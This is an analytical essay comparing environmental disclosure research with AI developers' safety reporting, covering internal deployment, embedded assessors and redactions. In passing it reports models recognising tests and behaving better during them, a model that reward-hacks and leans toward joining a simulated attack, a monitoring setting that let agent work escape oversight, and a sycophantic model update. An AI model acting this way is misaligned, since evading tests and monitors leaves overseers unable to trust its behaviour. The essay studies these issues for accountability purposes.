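Outsiders can't check everything a company does. If they watch one part closely, the company may improve that part and let the rest get worse, or publish more about that part and less about the rest. Scrutiny would then look more effective than it is, because researchers mostly measure the parts that outsiders watch.

### Why unwatched work suffers

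Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered. The opponents' argument has three premises:

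- Effort is limited, so time spent on one task leaves less for the others.
- The employer can measure some tasks but not others.
- Rewards follow what the employer can measure.

If all three hold, stronger rewards move effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. The same reasoning applies to a firm if campaigners, raters and regulators take the employer's place.

Suppose a factory's environmental team has 100 hours a month to divide between air and water pollution, which are equally harmful. The damage avoided on each is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour achieves less than the last. At first no outsider checks either one, and the team splits its time evenly. Then a rating agency starts scoring only air pollution, and the team moves all its time to air.

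| Hours on air | Hours on water | Air damage avoided | Water damage avoided | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 141 | 0 | 141 |

The factory's performance on air improves by 41 percent, but the total damage it avoids falls by 29 percent. The rating would have to lead the company to double the team's hours to make up the loss, as the last row shows.

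Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that in cases like this it can be best not to reward measured work at all. Homeowners, for example, rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus might pay less attention to detail. In their model, if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed fee is better than any bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

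By analogy, a narrow rating could be worse than none. But the result depends on people being willing to do some work without a reward. A factory that already ignores its river discharges can't divert effort from them, so a rating for air pollution can only help.

Work on one task may also advance the other, in which case rewarding one improves both. A factory that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide and less sulphur, even if outsiders measure only one of them.

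Experiments have found both patterns. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that a bonus for each piece produced raised quantity at the expense of quality. In a 2011 study, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly assigned some rural schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, to pay teachers bonuses for their pupils' results in maths and language. After two years, pupils in those schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Better reading probably helps a pupil learn science, so in a primary school, the tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers had to choose between may support each other.

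### What can move

A company under scrutiny can shift its reporting, its effort, or the harm itself. Suppose a factory has to start publishing its air emissions. It could stop publishing its water figures, which changes only what outsiders know. It could move engineers from water treatment to air filters, so that its water discharges slowly get worse. Or it could install equipment that washes pollutants out of the smoke and drains them into a river.

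Strictly speaking, only a change in reporting counts as displaced selective disclosure. To detect it, researchers would have to compare what companies published about unchecked topics before and after scrutiny of other topics increased. The best-known studies of displacement mostly measure effort or harm, so they show that companies respond to gaps in checking but not that they shift their omissions to unchecked topics.

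### Nursing homes

In 2002 the American agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid began publishing scores for nursing homes on selected aspects of care, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that quality improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into care, which suggests that they shifted resources toward the published measures. Demand also became sensitive to the scores, which gave homes a commercial reason to respond.

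The policy began in six states before it went nationwide, which gave Lu a comparison group. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, she used inspectors' reports on 5,434 homes to compare published and unpublished aspects of care in states with and without the scores. Non-profit homes shifted their efforts as much as for-profit homes did. Non-profits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished measures, though one might expect donors to support homes that put care first.

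Lu warns that the shift didn't necessarily lower overall quality, because the published measures may have been the most important. In the factory example, if air pollution did three times as much harm as water pollution, moving all 100 hours to air would raise the total damage avoided from 283 to 300. Some researchers also found that the nursing home policy had little overall effect on quality, except that homes with more competitors improved more than others.

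This is a shift of effort rather than selective disclosure, because the government chose what to publish. Inspectors still checked the unpublished aspects of care, and a determined family could look up the results. Care seems to have worsened where information was available but harder to find.

### Days when the monitors are off

American counties that exceed a national limit on fine dust in the air face costly restrictions on industry. Many official monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties.

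Zou found that particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had reached the annual limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been clean. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. The monitoring schedule is unrelated to weather or business cycles, so this is strong evidence that somebody was responding to the monitors.

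Local governments were probably involved. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day that asked residents to drive less and save energy. Counties as a whole bear the penalties, and a single factory rarely knows how close the county is to the limit.

Zou's evidence indicates that polluters cut back briefly while monitors were on and did not make up for it later. When 490 of the monitors shut down, pollution rose on the days they used to run and hardly changed on other days, which closed the gap between the two. The evidence therefore doesn't show pollution moving to where nobody is looking, though the study is often an obvious choice for making that point. Monitoring reduced pollution slightly one day in six, but it also made the official record look better than the air people usually breathed.

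Inspections of nursing homes have a similar effect. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nearly all the improvements ended as soon as an inspection did, though the ratings still helped predict which homes were better. A test that overstates everyone's usual performance can therefore still be useful for comparing them if they all prepare for it to a similar extent.

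More frequent checks can help. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, around monitors that ran one day in three. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The one-in-six schedule saved about $12 million a year across all the monitors on it.

### Pollution that goes elsewhere

In a 2019 study, Matthew Gibson examined plants in counties where federal law had tightened limits on air pollution. Using the toxic releases that plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency, he found that regulated plants raised their ratio of water pollution to air pollution by 177 percent. Regulating an average plant also raised air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants by 11 percent.

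The first figure can't show by itself how much harm moved to rivers, because the ratio of water to air pollution can rise when only air emissions fall. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes into the air and 10 into a river, a ratio of 0.10. If it cuts its air emissions to 36 tonnes and changes nothing else, the ratio rises to 0.28, an increase of about 177 percent. Earlier research by Michael Greenstone on iron and steel plants found no evidence of a shift to water pollution. The increase at unregulated plants is clearer evidence of displacement, and resembles the shift of greenhouse gas emissions to power plants that did not have to report.

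Gibson's study is about where pollution went, and companies reported all of it. If anything, it shows the value of a broad reporting requirement, because he could not have studied water pollution if plants had reported only their air emissions.

Companies can also sell the plants that outsiders criticise. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu (2025) found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure. The buyers were often the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers' environmental ratings improved, their compliance costs fell, and they emphasised their sustainability in later calls with investors.

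Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing selective disclosure being displaced. A company might have one plant that emits 300 tonnes a year and another that emits 100. If it sells the dirtier one, it can truthfully announce a 75 percent fall in its emissions without mentioning that the sold plant is still running. Marquis and Toffel's score would not reflect this, because the sold plant no longer counts towards the company's damage, so the company could publish every relevant figure and score 0.

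However, a sale does not prove that the seller meant to mislead. Buyers under less pressure can run a dirty plant more cheaply, so they may offer the best price. Outsiders can also follow a plant from one owner to the next, as long as it has to keep reporting.

### AI models used inside the company

System cards mostly describe models that developers release, but developers also use their most capable models themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's systems. A faulty or sabotaged model in such a role could corrupt safety research or the training of its successors. The paper also covers publicly available models, because they may have far more freedom and access inside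 the company than any customer would give them.

A system card can cover how a developer used models to build the one it is releasing. Other internal uses, such as continuing research, may never appear in a card because they are not linked to a release. The 2026 break-ins, which happened mostly during training or testing, also fell outside what a release document normally describes. State laws require developers to summarise risks from internal use, but the summaries go to officials.

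Charnock and colleagues list what developers could disclose and the risks of publishing it. The table condenses their proposals.

| Subject | What a developer could disclose | Why publishing it could be risky |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and the share of internal computing they use | It could reveal strategy and push rivals to move faster |
| Use | Which tasks models do, how long they work unsupervised, and how much of their work on training systems humans review | It could reveal working methods and attract criticism |
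| Safeguards | How the company monitors models and tests the monitoring | It could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get round the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, what uses are banned, and how staff report problems | It could expose weak procedures |

Secrecy is justified when disclosure would endanger safeguards, but not when it would merely expose embarrassingly weak procedures. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The reports would be updated every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changed significantly. The developer would still write the summary, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to the models would struggle to check it.

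They also note a concern that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, since they might have to disclose what they found. Developers would then be selective about what they investigate rather than what they publish, which is even harder for outsiders to see.

This is evidence of a gap, not a shift. Charnock and colleagues do not compare disclosure about internal use before and after outsiders began to scrutinise released models, and there was probably never a time when developers reported internal use well. Some recent changes go the other way:

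- Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was widely used inside the company during the later stages of its development. It also described a 24-hour period of safety testing before wide internal use.
- OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.
- A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses.
- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in May 2026.

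Rules could still displace harm. If they apply mainly when a developer releases a model, the developer has a reason to keep a risky model in-house for longer, though it would lose revenue. Researchers could look for this by checking whether the time between a model's first internal use and its release grew after California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers would first have to publish when internal use began.

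### Minor updates and agents

Developers also change models after release without publishing a new system card. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted that it had not specifically tested for this before release, and promised to tell users about future updates, including subtle ones. Also in April, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

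A developer could exploit this boundary by calling a large change a small one. California's law covers "substantially modified" versions of a model as well as new ones, and the developer decides, at least initially, what counts as substantial. But the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cases came before the law, so they cannot be responses to it. To show a shift, researchers would need to find that developers released more of their improvements as minor updates after the reporting duties began. Even that finding would be ambiguous, since frequent small updates are also a normal way to develop software.

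The evidence of a gap is stronger for agent products, since only four of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had their own system cards. But most of these products were new, so there was no earlier period of openness to compare them with. Their developers may never have started reporting on them, and many of those developers do not build the underlying models or face the duties of companies that do. The clearest sign of displacement would be a developer that published safety results for its chatbots but stopped publishing them when it sold the same abilities as an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a system card for at least one of their agents, which is some evidence against displacement.

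## Where the environmental comparison fails for AI safety claims

The evidence that scrutiny limits selective disclosure comes mostly from environmental reporting, and it rests on seven conditions:

- People can put rough prices on the harms.
- Outsiders have data that the company did not choose to publish.
- Companies learn their results whether or not they want to.
- Outsiders can tell good news from bad.
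- Publishing a result does no harm.
- Pollution stays the same whether or not anyone measures it.
- Researchers can compare many companies over several years.

AI developers meet these conditions less well than polluters do. But polluters don't fully meet them either, so some of the differences are smaller than they look.

### Prices and independent data

Regulators partly agree on which AI risks matter most. The EU's code names four, and the American state laws closely follow one another. But nobody has agreed on how much weight each risk should get, and in the invented system card those weights determined whether the developer looked selective.

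The prices put on environmental damage are also disputed. The 45-country study valued greenhouse gas damage at $31 a ton, while the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 in 2023. At the higher price, the imaginary company that reports its greenhouse gases and hides its arsenic would cause about $1.84 million of greenhouse gas damage instead of $300,000. Its report would then cover 72 percent of the total damage, and its score would fall from 0.2 to −0.22.

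The disagreement about AI risks is wider than the one about environmental risks, and harder to settle. Scientists can study past floods, but there is no record of AI-caused disasters on the scale that worries people most.

Independent data on AI safety are also scarcer. Researchers were able to catch American utilities reporting reductions while their emissions rose, because the utilities also had to file certified fuel records. AI developers file nothing comparable about safety. Outsiders can, however, repeat a test on a released model for as long as it stays available, whereas they cannot go back and sample a river as it was years ago. The shortage is therefore worst for what companies never release, such as internal models and the systems that monitor them.

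### Choosing not to know

A coal plant's fuel bills show roughly how much carbon it emits, even if nobody at the company wants to know. An AI developer usually has to decide to run a test to learn about its model's safety, so it can choose, test by test, how well informed it is (θ in Lyon and Maxwell's model).

Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability, which would delay the release at a cost of 50. The expected cost of testing is 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11. If the developer skips the test and the model has the ability, there is a 10 percent chance of a scandal that costs 300. The expected cost of skipping is 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6. A developer that cared only about these costs would skip the test unless outsiders penalised the missing result by more than 5.

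If a new rule doubled the cost of a bad result to 100, the expected cost of testing would rise to 21, and a firm would test only if the penalty for a blank exceeded 15. Harsher consequences for bad results can therefore discourage testing unless the rule also requires the test.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that expects such an order might prefer that nobody write a report.

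Chosen ignorance is probably limited, because developers want to know how capable the models they sell are, and the EU code requires signatories to assess its four risks. Polluters can also avoid knowledge, as American companies did when they declined to adopt ISO 14001. But a developer has less commercial reason to find out whether its models deceive people or whether its monitoring works. Anthropic, for example, reviews training tasks for any that might encourage a model to seek power, but says that it has not measured how well these reviews work and that some problematic tasks got through.

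A developer can also test half-heartedly. A weak test that finds nothing may mislead people more than no test, because it looks like evidence of safety.

### News that is good and bad at once

The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model has to be able to tell a success from a failure, but whether some AI results count as successes depends on the audience.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. The research group METR read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

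METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it left out the company's doubts, so it is a mild case of selective disclosure.

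It is less clear which audience the statement would please. Slower progress would reassure regulators and the public. Faster progress might attract investors, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November that Anthropic planned to sell shares publicly later that month. Environmental researchers have also studied firms with divided audiences. Kim and Lyon found that utilities exaggerated their reductions under some pressures and understated them under others.

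One way to decide whether a result is bad news for a developer is to check whether it crosses a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards under the developer's own safety framework. If it does, it is bad news whatever investors think. This test becomes less useful as developers weaken their frameworks. It isn't needed for results such as a failed safeguard, which is bad news for everyone.

### Secrecy for safety's sake

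Publishing a factory's arsenic emissions does not increase them, but a developer that publishes a working method for getting round its model's safeguards may help attackers. Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on internal deployments that publication can also push rivals to move faster.

These are honest reasons for secrecy, but a developer can also use them to hide something embarrassing. In November, Anthropic redacted much of an outside report on how quickly it was developing AI. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

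A developer's safety reason for withholding a fact is less convincing if the developer publishes similar facts when they are flattering. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. That disclosure makes it harder to argue that an overall rate of progress is too dangerous to publish, though explaining what causes the progress could still help rivals.

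Environmental regulators have faced a version of this problem. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to chemical plants' estimates of their worst possible accidents because it feared terrorists would use them. People can still read the estimates in government reading rooms, where they may take notes but not make copies. ISED similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer whose model is under test.

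Trusted readers would not have to check every withheld result. Suppose a developer withholds 35 results and says that all of them are dangerous to publish, when only 20 are. A reader who checked five of the 35, chosen at random, would find at least one harmless result about 95 percent of the time.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise when someone samples a river for pollution. In research that Charnock and colleagues cite, the share of cases in which the output of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent at one point in training to more than 20 percent later. They also describe a model that Anthropic calls "Hacker-Opus", which tends to pursue high marks in training at the expense of the intended task. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe problems in it, yet it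 was strongly inclined to join a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The tests may have missed this because the model recognised them or because they measured the wrong thing.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10 percent of all others. If it recognises 20 percent of its tests, it will misbehave in 8.2 percent of all tests. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90 percent of the tests, the figure will fall to 1.9 percent. The developer could then honestly report a large improvement, even though the new model behaves no better in ordinary use.

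Polluters have exploited tests too. Volkswagen's cars ran software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and American counties had cleaner air on days when the monitors were running. But people at Volkswagen wrote that software, so somebody in the company knew the cars' true emissions. When a model recognises a test, the developer may be as misled as the readers of its reports. Lyon and Maxwell's activist then cannot expose the failure, because nobody knows about it. Observing models in ordinary use would help, but this usually requires access to the developer's records.

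### Too few companies

The 45-country study covered 4,750 companies, while SaferAI found 12 AI developers with safety frameworks to score. If researchers split those 12 into two groups of six, they would have a good chance of detecting only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. The strongest relationship in the 45-country study was 0.44 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size would take more than 160 developers.

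Researchers could instead study many tests or models at each developer, but results from the same company are not independent. Tests also change as models improve, so results from different years are hard to compare.

### Where the comparison holds

Incidents with victims outside the company meet most of the conditions for the environmental comparison. The victim has its own records and can often estimate the damage, although it doesn't always notice the incident, as in the Medicare breach. A break-in is bad news for any audience, and announcing it does little harm once the victim has fixed the security flaw. The agents have already acted, so being watched cannot make them behave better. The environmental research is therefore a better guide to incidents like the Hugging Face attack than to most safety tests.

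The comparison also works for marketing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) compares greenwashing with companies' exaggerated claims about their use of AI. For example, Elsayed likens an ethics pledge that no policy, board or audit supports to a sustainability pledge that changes nothing. Outsiders can check some of these claims by asking whether the board or audit exists. But her comparison is conceptual, and she does not test whether scrutiny reduces such claims.

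### Assessors inside the company

There are few AI developers, which makes statistical analysis difficult but close supervision practical. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently at the largest banks. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Independent evaluators working inside a developer could find out which tests it had run, read records of models doing ordinary work, and judge whether a redaction protected the public or the company.

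In March 2026, METR ran a small, three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR's researcher found that changing a single setting could make the system mislabel the work of internal agents, largely removing that work from monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another weakness within 24 hours of learning of it.

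The second trial followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but they could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publishing what assessors find.

| What becomes public | What outsiders learn | What they still cannot see |
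|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Whether a review took place |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer, purpose and dates | Any findings |
| A summary report | Main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Most of the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and open questions | Redacted details |

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.

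They also consider letting developers block publication of a review's findings as long as its purpose and dates become public. They think such a bare statement provides very little accountability and might falsely reassure people, but it may be more useful than that. In Dye's model, firms can hide bad results because outsiders are unsure whether they have any results at all. A statement that a review took place removes much of that uncertainty, so readers would have reason to suspect a developer that blocked the report. This would work only if readers noticed the missing report and the developer had no plausible safety reason for blocking it.

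### Who appoints the assessors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have chosen their own assessors. The Gujarat audit trial assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, but none of these arrangements does either.

Assessors are funded in different ways. METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it model access and usage credits. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

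An assessor that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the developer could decline to renew its access. Charnock and colleagues warn that if developers decide when reviews happen, they may invite assessors when they expect good results. Developers that host assessors also take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid, much as firms that stay silent in Lyon and Maxwell's model avoid the activist.

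### What they see and may publish

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms. OpenAI named its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares five of the arrangements.

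| Assessor and developer | What the assessor sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and staff much as internal risk teams do, except customer data, legal advice and details of model design | Its own assessments, with redactions in set categories but no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material on agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
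| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Independent findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits.

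OpenAI's terms give Apollo's assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms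 do not meet Altman's commitment.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to outside assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, some of their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to speak to assessors.

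Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. That right should at least make refusals visible, so readers can ask why OpenAI refused.

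The most informative result so far came from a review that Anthropic began with METR before making its September commitment. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss.

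METR's review is much better than the company's own summary, because METR could point out that the August risk report understated the acceleration. But readers have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second assessor might have read it differently. Anthropic could let another independent group examine the same evidence without publishing any of it.

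It is too early to judge the OpenAI assessments. Transluce planned to spend six weeks at the company. Apollo planned to spend four months there but had not said when it would start, so its work is unlikely to be complete before mid-March 2027.
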